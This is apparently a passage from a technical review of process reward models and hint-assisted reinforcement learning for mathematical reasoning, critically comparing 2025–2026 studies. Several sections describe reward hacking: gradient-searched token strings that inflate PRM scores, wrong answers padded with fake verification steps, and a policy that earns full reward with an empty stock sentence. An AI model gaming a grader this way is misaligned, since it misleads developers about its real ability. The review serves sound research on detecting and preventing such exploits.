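Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, looked for exploitable errors in two families of open PRMs. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM (1.5B and 7B parameters) estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so they used its score for the last step as the score for the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score instead.

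They first had OpenAI's GPT-4o edit existing solutions and recorded how the score changed. An automated check confirmed that each edit worked as intended, and the researchers inspected the original and edited solutions when their scores differed by more than 0.5. The table gives the average changes on a scale from 0 to 1. The first four edits keep the mathematics intact, and the last four damage the solution or its link to the question.

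| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make them terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

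Changes in wording hardly affect either PRM's score, but both scores drop when the numbers in the question no longer match those in the solution. The PRMs differ most on unfounded assumptions, such as "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" added to a problem about remainders. Skywork's score drops only slightly for these edits, which may be partly reasonable, since an assumption that later steps never use need not change the chance of reaching the right answer.

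The paper's text and table give contradictory results for swapped questions. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises a solution paired with the wrong question, with score changes clustering around −0.8, while Qwen mostly fails to. In the table, however, Qwen has the larger average drop. Skywork's average change is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of its changes could be −0.8 or lower. This test therefore doesn't establish which PRM is better at spotting a mismatch.

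Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) independently found that removing the question has a weak effect. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, they had a 7-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions per problem and used the smaller Skywork PRM to choose among them. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 64.4% without a PRM, 66.5% with one and 66.1% when the PRM scored the solutions without the question, so most of the benefit remained. With four solutions to choose from, only about half of the benefit remained. Accuracy was 66.2% with the question and 65.3% without it.

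All 16 solutions were for the same problem, and a written solution usually repeats the important numbers, so the PRM can rank them by how well their steps fit together. Xu and colleagues found that the score changed more when they altered the question's numbers than when they deleted the question, which suggests that the PRM checks for consistency between the parts it is given. That may be enough for choosing among genuine attempts at the problem, but a policy in training could exploit it by writing a consistent solution to an easier problem.

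### Extra steps and reordered steps

Neither PRM's scores changed much when steps were wordier, so Tiwari and colleagues suggest that PRMs largely lack the preference for length found in older reward models. However, their edits changed the amount of text within a step, and adding whole steps has a different effect.

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EST-PRM* on 4,687 solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems. They had a model corrupt about half of the solutions by inserting a plausible mistake into correct work. They then added steps that only restated earlier ones, reordered steps where the logic allowed it, or inserted phrases such as "clearly". Human annotators checked a sample of 500 to confirm that the edits left the reasoning valid. The table shows the percentage of solutions whose score rose by more than a tenth.

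| PRM | Restatements added | Steps reordered | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6 | 21.5 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8 | 15.1 | 8.1 |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4 | 32.8 | 6.5 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8 | 30.2 | 9.5 |
| RLHFlow PRM | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

None of these edits makes a solution more correct, so an ideal PRM would have zeros throughout. The percentages overstate the problem somewhat, because a rise from 0.05 to 0.056 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 0.56. For example, adding restatements raised the score of 22.4% of solutions under Math-Shepherd, although the average score fell slightly. RLHFlow's low figures are also less impressive than they look, because its scores correlated with correctness at only 0.10 before any edit, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 for the other four PRMs.

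Shihab and Afrin (2026), two of the same researchers, ran a harsher test in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. They started from correct solutions to grade-school problems and searched for edits that made the answer wrong while raising the score. The search tried five kinds of edit at five sizes and kept the most successful example of each combination. On Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, it found 44 such edits when a solution's score was the average of its step scores, but only one when it was the lowest step score. The largest increase among the 44 was 0.294.

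Nearly all the successful edits changed the answer and then added fluent steps claiming to verify it. A control experiment rules out deception as the reason they worked. Harmless padding that made no claim to verify the answer produced 47 successes, while edits that only corrupted the mathematics produced none. The padding scored above the solution's average and so raised it. On harder MATH problems, using the minimum step score instead of the average reduced the number of exploits by less than on easier ones, from 41 to 19, but it cut the largest gain from 0.232 to 0.020.

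Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning goes too far on this evidence. It is fairer to say that PRMs detect some errors well and overlook others, and that the overlooked ones differ from model to model. Changing the numbers in a question leaves the solution just as fluent, yet it cut Qwen's average score by 0.85. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, also found that PRMs trained on mathematics chose among computer programs about as well as PRMs built for code, which would be surprising if they responded only to mathematical style.

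### Strings that raise the score

Tiwari and colleagues next looked for text that would raise the score of any flawed solution. They took eight flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems and added a string of up to 100 tokens. To find the string, they started with a blend of all possible tokens at each position, used the PRM's gradients to adjust the blend towards a higher score, and gradually narrowed each position to a single token.

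A search found a string of 100 tokens that raised the average score given by the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM from 0.237 to 0.954. The same string raised the scores of eight flawed solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which the search had not used, from 0.305 to 0.924. Many of the tokens were connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Scores from the 7-billion-parameter version rose much less, from 0.287 to at most 0.352.

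Qwen's score fell from 0.658 without a string to 0.437 with a 100-token string. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the drop to the use of the minimum step score, because a string that improves one step may make another worse. But the search may simply have failed to find a good string, since it was meant to raise the score and ended well below where it started. The researchers also changed the test for Qwen, placing the string between the question and the solution, since text added after an error can't raise the minimum. The result therefore shows that one method of attack failed, and reinforcement learning soon found another.

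### Training on the score alone

Gradient attacks need access to the PRM's internals and produce odd strings that a policy might never write. In their last stage, Tiwari and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, using a PRM's score as the only reward and checking the answers separately.

With the small Skywork PRM, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one problem in a set of 30. The policy had learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions.

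With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematical claim and therefore no error for the PRM to find. Using the minimum in PURE also encouraged this kind of empty reply. GRPO cannot recover from it because a group of identical rollouts provides no learning signal.

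The PRM that had resisted the optimised strings failed completely against a short, natural sentence. Resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence of what a policy will find in training, where it can skip the difficult steps entirely.

PRM rewards may still improve reasoning in other settings. The AIME problems used in these runs are extremely hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so accuracy could not have risen much even if the policy had improved. Cheng and colleagues trained larger models on easier problems, and with a PRM as the only reward, those models became more accurate before they collapsed. Most practical systems also reward verified answers, and the stock sentence would have earned nothing from that reward.

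### How much of the gain was style

The Skywork policy's reward could have risen because its reasoning had improved without yet reaching correct answers, or because it had picked up a style that the PRM favoured. To distinguish these explanations, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. If the gain came from better reasoning, the rewording should not lower the score.

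| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered the score to 0.472, removing 0.169, or 43% of the gain. The policy had not trained on these problems, so it had learned general habits rather than phrases that suited particular questions.

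In the first stage of the study, rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.02 on average, so the drop of 0.169 is unusual. A PRM can evidently score typical solutions about the same however they are worded and still reward the particular wording a model learns in training. Tests on existing solutions can miss this kind of weakness.

The 43% is an estimate because the researchers do not report scores for reworded solutions from the starting policy. If rewording had also lowered those scores by 0.02, the gain after rewording would be 0.472 − 0.226 = 0.246, and the share due to style would be 38%. The estimate also depends on GPT-4o rewording bad solutions faithfully. If it fixed mistakes, the style share would look too small, and if it introduced them, the share would look too large.

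The other 57% of the gain is unexplained and should not be read as better reasoning. Rewording keeps the number of steps, their order and what each one claims, and a policy can game a PRM through any of these. For example, a solution that opens with a long plan and never carries it out would still do so after rewording. With accuracy near zero, the test therefore estimates only one kind of gaming.

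### When step labels compete with correct answers

Rewarding verified final answers should limit gaming, but only if the step rewards don't outweigh the answer reward. In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) checked how often they do in VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from many subjects. Each line of a solution is labelled 1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor. They added up each solution's labels, added 1 if the final answer was correct, and identified the highest-scoring solution to each question.

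Wrong solutions that ranked first or tied for first made up 3.2% of the dataset. Correct solutions that did not rank first made up 44.8%, or 86% of all correct solutions. Some of these lost to wrong solutions, but others lost to longer correct ones, which distorts the policy's style without making its answers worse.

The Delta rule from Gao, Xu and colleagues reduced the share of correct solutions that missed first place to 0.6%, but wrong solutions in first place rose to 13.5%. Delta leaves the first line's label in the total, so a wrong solution with a good first line can outscore a correct one with a poor first line.

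Forbes and colleagues propose a simple correction, which is to subtract a solution's average label from each of its labels so that they add up to zero. For example, labels of 1, 1 and −1 have an average of 1/3, so they become 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. The total reward for a solution is then the reward for its answer, and both kinds of error fell to zero. They also adapted a second method, which changes the step rewards only as much as needed to keep correct solutions ahead, and it had the same result.

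The zeros follow from the arithmetic, so they confirm that the method does what its formula implies. The researchers re-scored existing solutions and trained no policy, so the results don't show how well a policy would learn from the adjusted rewards. The correction also needs a verified answer for every problem, because without one every solution would total zero.

### Text unlike the PRM's training data

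Training changes how a policy writes, and a PRM may be less reliable on the new style even if the policy isn't exploiting the PRM's flaws. Reasoning models are an important case because they write long passages that try an approach, express doubt about it and start again, whereas the solutions used to train most PRMs move steadily from question to answer.

Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to guide seven models as they wrote. At each step, a model produced five continuations, and the system kept the one the reward model scored highest. The four standard mathematics models improved on all three benchmarks. DeepSeekMath-7B, for example, went from 36% to 48% on MATH problems. For the three reasoning models, eight of the nine results fell, by 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

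The exception is DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, which rose from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. That is more than the 32% it solved when only one of four independent attempts had to succeed. The paper does not explain this result, which fits poorly with its conclusion that PRMs consistently fail to help reasoning models.

To find out what the PRM was responding to, Dontsov and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. They identified 50 features that were more active on text from reasoning models. Of these, 40 responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and special characters, and 10 responded to mathematical content.

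This fits the idea that the PRM treats such text superficially, but it doesn't show that formatting determines 80% of the score. The researchers picked out the features that distinguish the two kinds of text, and formatting is one of the most obvious differences between them. They could have tested its effect on the score directly by switching the features off and measuring the change. A simpler test, which used a linear formula to predict the PRM's scores from its activity at each layer, gives better evidence. For reasoning models, the formula explained over 60% of the variation from the second layer onward, whereas for ordinary solutions its predictions were close to useless in the early layers and improved only later. The PRM's scores for reasoning models therefore seem to depend more on features that need little processing.

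The study involved no training, so it can't show that a policy would exploit these features. It does suggest a second way for a PRM to fail. Developers want reinforcement learning to teach a policy to reconsider its own work, but a fixed PRM may score that behaviour less accurately as the policy learns it.

### Repairing the scorer

Some of these problems were known well before the 2026 tests. In its January 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model trained mainly on rewards for correct answers, DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. It said that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and that their correctness is hard to judge because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels did not scale. It also expected models to game a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM to counter this would take more resources and complicate the process. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful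 for ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

One response to the last concern is to make the PRM easier to retrain. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, in which the PRM is a language model and its reward for each token is a scaled log-ratio between its own probability for the token and a reference model's. PRIME can train this PRM on final answers alone, without step labels, so it updates the PRM on the policy's latest rollouts throughout training. In the paper's comparison, a fixed PRM became less accurate as the policy changed, while an updated one remained accurate.

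Updating the PRM most directly addresses the problem of unfamiliar text, because the PRM keeps training on what the policy currently writes. It may not remove other weaknesses. PRIME's labels record only whether the final answer was right, so a faulty solution that reaches the right answer by luck still counts as a good example. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also warn that a scorer and a policy that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of eliminating them.

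A generative PRM instead writes out its assessment of a step before giving a verdict. In EST-PRM, Shihab and colleagues included a rough equivalent by asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, to judge the steps. Its verdicts were much steadier than the scores of most PRMs. None of the three kinds of edit reduced their correlation with correctness by more than 0.014, compared with up to 0.152 for Math-Shepherd and 0.089 for Qwen.

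The general-purpose model was steadier than Qwen's PRM but less accurate. Its correlation fell only from 0.340 to about 0.326 after the most damaging edit, while Qwen's PRM fell from 0.434 to 0.345 in its own worst case, which was still higher. Math-Shepherd, Skywork and DeepSeek's PRM all ended up lower than the general-purpose model. Writing out a judgement may therefore help against added and reordered steps, but EST-PRM did not test how such a judge performs when a policy trains against it.

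Shihab and colleagues also tried to detect manipulated solutions without changing the PRM. Checking for scores outside the normal range caught almost nothing, because the edited solutions scored within it. Correcting for length helped detect added steps but could not detect reordered ones. The most balanced method used the lower of the PRM's score and the general-purpose model's score. It achieved 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

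Adversarial training tries to correct the PRM itself by retraining it on examples that fooled it. Shihab and Afrin split their grade-school problems in two, collected 20 successful attacks on one half and briefly retrained a small set of added weights in Qwen's PRM. The retraining pushed each altered solution's score below that of the correct original, while keeping scores on ordinary solutions close to their old values. They then searched again for attacks, this time on the 54 problems in the other half.

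| Measure on the 54 held-out problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a successful attack | 8 | 2 to 4 |
| Largest rise in score | 0.333 | 0.177 to 0.212 |
| Ranking of correct above incorrect solutions (1 is perfect) | 0.884 | 0.915 to 0.935 |

The ranges cover three repeats of the retraining. Attacks became rarer and weaker, and the PRM got slightly better at ranking solutions, although its scores became less accurate as probabilities. The repair didn't need the elaborate search, since training on randomly chosen attacks worked at least as well. Training on ordinary solutions alone changed nothing, so the improvement came from the examples of attacks.

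All 20 attacks used in the repair consisted of a wrong answer followed by steps presented as verification. Such attacks succeed when step scores are averaged, and using the minimum score instead had already blocked nearly all of them on similar problems. Shihab and Afrin also tried new wordings of the attacks, but these had so rarely fooled the original PRM that the test provided little evidence about the repair. They did not train a policy on the repaired PRM's scores, so it is unknown whether the repair would withstand a policy that can find its own attacks.

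## Hints and feedback given in training and withdrawn in use

Hints, like step rewards, address the problem that outcome rewards give no learning signal when every rollout fails. The training system uses hints to make the question easier until some rollouts succeed, whereas step rewards grade the failures more finely. The reward still comes from checking the final answer, so there is no learned score to game. The risk is that the policy gets better at using hints, which won't be available after training.

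### How a hint restores the learning signal

Take the fraction problem from the first section, and suppose the policy nearly always forgets to double the 7. Hint-assisted training with GRPO then works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight rollouts for the question. All are wrong, so every advantage is zero.
2. The training system adds a hint, such as "Multiply both terms in the bracket by 2", and the policy writes eight new rollouts.
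3. Four of these reach 14 and get an advantage of +1. The other four get −1.
4. The update makes the successful solutions more probable, and the failed ones less probable, given the question and the hint together.

The hint has to be the right strength. If the policy solves a question with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For eight rollouts, this is about 8% when p is 0.01, 99% when p is 0.5, and 8% again when p is 0.99, so a hint that gives the solution away restores almost no signal.

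Success with hints may not carry over to questions without them, because step 4 trains the policy only on the hinted question. The policy uses the same parameters with and without the hint, so an improvement in one case often improves the other. But the policy can raise its success rate with hints by learning either to expand brackets or to follow whatever instruction comes after the question. The answer checker rewards both equally, though only learning to expand brackets helps when there is no hint.

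Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaf-GRPO*, tested a possible remedy: generating the rollout with the hint but updating the policy as if the hint had not been there. This made training less stable. GRPO scales each update by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and works best when that ratio stays close to 1. If the policy writes "14" with probability 0.95 given the hint and 0.05 without it, the ratio starts at about 0.05. Removing the hint for the update gave an average of 47.3% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.9% when the hint was kept and 45.2% for GRPO without hints. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, saw a similar drop, from 59.2% to 56.5%, with a different model and training set. Keeping the hint for the update worked better in both studies, but it trains the policy on a task it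 will not face in use.

### Giving hints only when the policy is stuck

Both methods give hints on questions where every rollout fails, so hints should become rarer as the policy improves. Neither removes hints at a fixed point in training.

Scaf-GRPO gives no hints during the first 15% of training, because some early failures come from problems the policy can overcome by itself, such as an unfamiliar answer format. After that, it offers increasingly concrete hints, starting with a relevant concept or formula, then a plan, then steps of the calculation. DeepSeek-R1 writes the hints in advance from reference solutions. The search stops at the first hint that leads to a correct rollout, which replaces one of the eight failed rollouts.

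In the resulting group, the hinted success has an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the seven failures about −0.4. The update reinforces the success under the hinted question and penalises the failures under the original one. It therefore directly trains the policy only on what to avoid when the question appears as users would ask it.

Even so, Scaf-GRPO improved the accuracy of all five models that Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained, when tested without hints. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.9% with Scaf-GRPO, compared with 45.2% with ordinary GRPO. Three-quarters of this gain comes from ten additional correct answers on three small competition sets. When the researchers sampled 16 answers per question instead of one, the averages were 48.1% with Scaf-GRPO and 44.8% with ordinary GRPO, so a gain of about three points is a safer estimate.

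The timing of hints seemed to matter. Giving them from the start of training reduced the average from 50.9% to 46.2%, while starting between 10% and 40% of the way through gave 49.5% to 50.9%. The researchers attribute the drop to dependence on hints, which is plausible, but about 80% of the difference comes from eight problems in the two AIME sets. Measuring dependence would also require scores with hints, which the comparison doesn't include.

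They also counted training questions that the policy at first solved only with a hint and later solved unaided. Over 300 training steps, there were 2,670 such questions for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,123 that went from never being solved to being solved under ordinary GRPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the counts were 483 and 434. This is fairly direct evidence that a policy can still solve questions after the hints are removed. But the policy saw the same questions repeatedly, so it may have remembered some solutions, and many hard questions also became solvable under ordinary GRPO, without hints.

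In SAGE, a method from Liao and colleagues, the policy writes its own hints during training by condensing the reference solution into a plan at one of three levels of detail. Each time a question comes up, SAGE first tries it without a hint and adds detail only if every rollout fails. It then replaces the whole group of failed rollouts with ones written under the hint, which avoids comparing answers to two different prompts.

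A faster variant, SAGE-LIGHT, raises a question's hint level whenever its success rate in the previous pass through the data was below 35%, but never lowers it, so a question that once needed a detailed hint keeps it for the rest of training, even if the policy could now solve it without one. Full SAGE scored 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points higher on all three models tested. This fits the idea that a policy needs continued practice without hints, although SAGE also took nearly twice as long to train.

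SAGE raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, without hints at test time, by 2.0 points over ordinary GRPO for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3 for Qwen3-4B. The share of training questions for which Llama never produced a correct rollout fell from 40.2% with GRPO to 30.0% with SAGE. For Qwen3-4B, that share fell only from 1.3% to 1.0%, a difference of about 45 of the 15,000 questions, so its accuracy gain probably came mostly from questions the model could already solve occasionally with GRPO.

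Liao and colleagues also ran Scaf-GRPO on their own training set, where it scored 0.1 to 0.4 points below ordinary GRPO on all three models. They used questions of every difficulty and hints from GPT-5.2, whereas Zhang, Wu and colleagues had removed the easiest questions and half of those that the policy sometimes solved. The benefit of a hint therefore seems to depend heavily on the questions and the source of the hint.

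### Hint reliance

A hint can restore the learning signal by suggesting an approach or by doing the difficult step itself. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a measure to tell these apart. For a solution τ that the policy writes after seeing question q and hint h, the hint reliance is

ρ(τ) = log π(τ | q, h) − log π(τ | q)

A value near zero means the policy would have been about as likely to write the same solution without the hint. A value of 3 means the hint made the solution about 20 times as likely. The reliance of a hint, written as ρ below, is the average of ρ(τ) over correct solutions written with that hint.

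This average is connected to the policy's success rates with the hint, p_h, and without it, p. The probability of any correct solution is the chance of being correct at all times the chance of that particular solution among the correct ones. With the hint, this is p_h · P_h(τ | correct), and without it, p · P(τ | correct). Dividing the first by the second, taking the logarithm and averaging over correct hinted solutions gives

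ρ = log(p_h / p) + KL(P_h(· | correct) ‖ P(· | correct))

The last term is the KL divergence between the correct solutions written with the hint and those written without it. Since it can't be negative, ρ is at least log(p_h / p), which rearranges to

p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ)

Suppose the policy succeeds half the time with a hint. If the reliance is 0.7, it must succeed at least 0.5 × e^(−0.7) of the time without the hint, or about 25%. If the reliance is 3, this minimum falls to about 2.5%.

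A policy with high reliance may still be able to solve the problem without the hint. With a reliance of 3, the unaided success rate could be 2.5%, with the KL term at zero. It could also be 50%, with all the reliance coming from the KL term because the policy uses a different method or wording without the hint. Xia and colleagues saw the effect of wording when they introduced hints with a phrase like "Here is a hint to help you". The policy then began solutions with "Given the hint", which it would hardly ever write otherwise, and reliance rose even though the phrase has no bearing on the mathematics. They now append the hint without an introduction.

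### What the bound leaves open

Their training method, HiLL, uses hint reliance to train a second language model, the hinter. When all eight rollouts on a question fail, the hinter sees the question, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and writes four hints. The policy writes eight rollouts for each. A valid hint then receives the reward

(1 − p_h^G − (1 − p_h)^G) · exp(−max(ρ̂, 0)/T)

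The first factor is the chance that a group has mixed results, and the second penalises reliance, with T = 0.3. ρ̂ is the reliance divided by the number of tokens in each solution. HiLL trains the policy on the rollouts from the best hint and trains the hinter on all four rewards.

The bound holds for the policy that wrote the rollouts, but what matters for training is what the policy can do after the update. On the questions where HiLL intervenes, the unaided success rate p is usually low already. If p were 25%, eight failures in a row would occur only about 10% of the time. If p is 1% and the hint raises it to 50%, the reliance has to be at least log 50, or about 3.9, however much the policy learns from the hint. It is reasonable to expect more to carry over from solutions that are already fairly probable under the policy without the hint, but this is a hypothesis about learning that the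 theorem does not prove.

Dividing by length weakens the connection further. In the fraction problem, suppose that the policy makes no other mistakes, and that the hint raises the probability of writing 14 instead of 7 at the crucial step from 0.05 to 0.95. The reliance is log(0.95/0.05), about 2.9, and the bound equals the unaided success rate of 5%. But in a 100-token solution, ρ̂ is only 0.029, which would put the bound at 92%. In HiLL's reward, the hint would lose only 9% of its value, although it supplied the one step that the policy usually gets wrong without it.

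Changes that affect many tokens, such as a different writing style, can lead to a larger penalty for a hint than this. The division keeps long solutions from being penalised for their length, since total reliance tends to grow with length. But the guarantee for total reliance doesn't hold after the division, which leaves only a heuristic, so the case for HiLL has to rest on its results.

### What penalising reliance achieved

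Xia and colleagues trained two policies on the 15,000 questions used by Liao and colleagues, whose paper is also the source of the scores for the earlier methods. The table gives average accuracy without hints on six mathematics benchmarks and on two tests that cover other subjects.

| Training method | Llama-3.2-3B, maths (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, other (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, maths (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, other (%) |
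|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.9 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| Scaf-GRPO | 21.5 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 47.5 |
| SAGE | 23.9 | 34.0 | 42.3 | 48.6 |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 35.3 | 44.2 | 51.0 |

HiLL comes first in every column, but its lead over GRPO and SAGE has more than one possible cause. Its hinter started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which Liao and colleagues found to be far better at these benchmarks than either policy, while SAGE's policies wrote their own hints. HiLL also took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long per training step as GRPO. Comparing HiLL with and without the penalty is more informative about the penalty's effect, since both versions train a hinter from the same model. The penalty added 0.9 and 1.5 points in mathematics and 0.8 and 1.8 points on the other tests, which are small but consistent gains. On the Llama model, HiLL with the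 penalty also beat the version without it at all three values of T that the researchers tried.

The penalty also made the hints shorter, with fewer mathematical expressions. For a problem about the path of an intersection point, HiLL's 18-word hint was to express the point in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. Without the penalty, the hinter wrote a 108-word hint that set up the coordinates and the equations. The policy succeeded in about one of eight attempts with the short hint and three of eight with the long one.

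Not every short hint was conceptual. Another example asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is exactly 25, and HiLL's hint mentions "a result just above 25". A number takes few tokens, so the length-normalised penalty is poorly suited to catching it. HiLL's separate rule against revealing the answer also failed to block this hint.

Hint reliance stayed low throughout training with the penalty and climbed steadily without it. The policy may have grown more dependent on hints, but the hinter was also changing, and more revealing hints would raise reliance even if the policy stayed the same. The benchmark scores don't distinguish between these explanations, because they all come from tests without hints.

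### How far the learning spreads

A policy may solve its training questions without hints and still have learned less that applies to other questions. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, tested this on competitive programming. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 problems and measured its success at five distances from them:

- **D0:** the training problem itself, solved in Python;
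- **D1:** the same problem, solved in C++;
- **D2:** the same task with a new story, so that a maze game becomes a railway, for example;
- **D3:** a different problem from the same family of algorithms;
- **D4:** a problem chosen without regard to the training problem.

Two of the runs added hints to the training problems, one with pseudocode and the other with the key idea. To compare what the methods learn beyond the training problems, the researchers chose checkpoints with the same score on D0. Each score is the share of attempts that passed all of a problem's tests. The hinted runs reached 0.60 after 70 and 60 steps, while ordinary GRPO took 170. The table gives these checkpoints and some others from the same runs.

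| Training | Steps | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 60 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| GRPO | 120 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| GRPO | 170 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| GRPO with pseudocode | 70 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| GRPO with key idea | 60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
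| GRPO with key idea | 110 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

At a D0 score of 0.60, the hinted policies do about as well as the unhinted one on the same problems in C++ or with a new story. On problems from the same family, they score 0.22 and 0.23, slightly below the untrained model, while ordinary GRPO scores 0.33. On unrelated problems, they score above the untrained model but 0.06 to 0.08 below ordinary GRPO.

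This differs from scaffold dependence because the hinted policies still succeeded on the training problems without hints, and even on disguised versions of them. However, they seem not to have gained the broader improvement that ordinary GRPO brought. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues suggest that hints make successful solutions easier to find but tie the learning to the particular problem.

Matching on D0 also means comparing runs of very different lengths. After 60 steps each, the policy trained with key ideas and the one trained by ordinary GRPO score almost the same on D3 and D4, and the hinted policy is far ahead on the training problems. So up to that point the hints had not reduced far transfer. But the hinted policy's D3 score is still only 0.21 at step 110, while ordinary GRPO has reached 0.33 by step 120, although their D4 scores are equal. More training did not close the D3 gap, so the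 shorter run does not fully explain it.

Each D3 score is based on 64 problems, so a gap of 0.10 corresponds to about six problems, and the standard error of a single score near 0.3 can be as large as 0.06. Comparing policies on the same problems reduces that uncertainty, and both kinds of hint show a gap. But repeated checkpoints come from the same few training runs, so they can't show whether a new run would give the same result. The researchers repeated their main comparison with 256 training problems and with a second model, but left the hinted methods out of both checks. With 256 problems, ordinary GRPO and supervised training on reference solutions performed about equally on D3 and D4, although GRPO had been well ahead with 64. The gap between hinted and unhinted training might also shrink with more training problems.

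The mathematics results also suggest that hints do not always narrow what a policy learns. SAGE and HiLL raised scores on tests outside mathematics, although their training used only mathematics. They used 15,000 questions and gave hints only after complete failure, whereas the programming experiment used 64 problems that the untrained model could already solve occasionally. Hints may do more harm where the policy could have found its own solution. That would also fit Scaf-GRPO's weaker results when hints began at the start of training.

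### Feedback between attempts

A hint in the prompt is fixed before the policy starts to write. A verifier can instead give feedback on the first attempt, which the policy sees when it tries again. The identity for hint reliance also applies to this feedback, because the proof doesn't assume anything about where the extra input comes from. But the experiments with hints don't show how much the policy would depend on feedback, since feedback also changes which attempts the policy gets to revise.

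Suppose a verifier checks each first attempt, and the policy gets a second attempt only if the first was wrong. If, for example, the first attempt solves 60% of problems and the second solves half of the rest, the total is 80%. In training, every second attempt follows a wrong answer, so the policy can learn to always change its answer.

After deployment, the verifier is no longer available. The policy solves 60% of problems if it stops after one attempt. If the user asks it to reconsider every answer, its habit of changing everything may lower its accuracy. It might still fix its answers to 20% of the problems but turn half of its 60% of correct answers into wrong ones, which leaves it with 50%. Training could discourage this by also asking for a second attempt after correct answers, without revealing which are correct, and rewarding the final answer. The policy would then be rewarded for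 keeping correct answers.

If success on the second attempt earns as much reward as success on the first, the policy has little incentive to get the first one right when help is likely to follow. It could even use the first attempt to test a guess. Rewarding later successes less would strengthen the incentive to succeed on the first attempt, but would not by itself teach the policy to find errors.

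Some tools used in training remain available after it. A programming model that relies on a compiler loses nothing if its users also provide one. The risk comes from information available only in the training environment, such as the expected outputs of the tests that grade the program. A model that sees these between attempts can learn to patch the reported failures without learning to devise its own tests. Whether tool feedback counts as a scaffold therefore depends on where the developer plans to use the model.

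### Search guided by a PRM

When a PRM guides a search, the policy continues from the steps the PRM selected, although its input doesn't include the PRM's scores. Training on the resulting solutions therefore changes the policy's inputs as well as its reward.

Guided search can raise accuracy substantially before any training. Suppose a problem needs five steps, each proposed step is correct with probability 0.8 whenever the earlier steps are correct, and one wrong step ruins the solution. Without search, the policy solves 0.8⁵ of such problems, or 33%. With four independent proposals per step and a perfect PRM to select among them, it solves 99%. Real PRMs are much less reliable, but the standard mathematics models that Dontsov and colleagues tested still gained from guided search without further training. Switching the search off would undo that gain, so a model trained with the search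 would count as scaffold-dependent only if it lost more accuracy than that.

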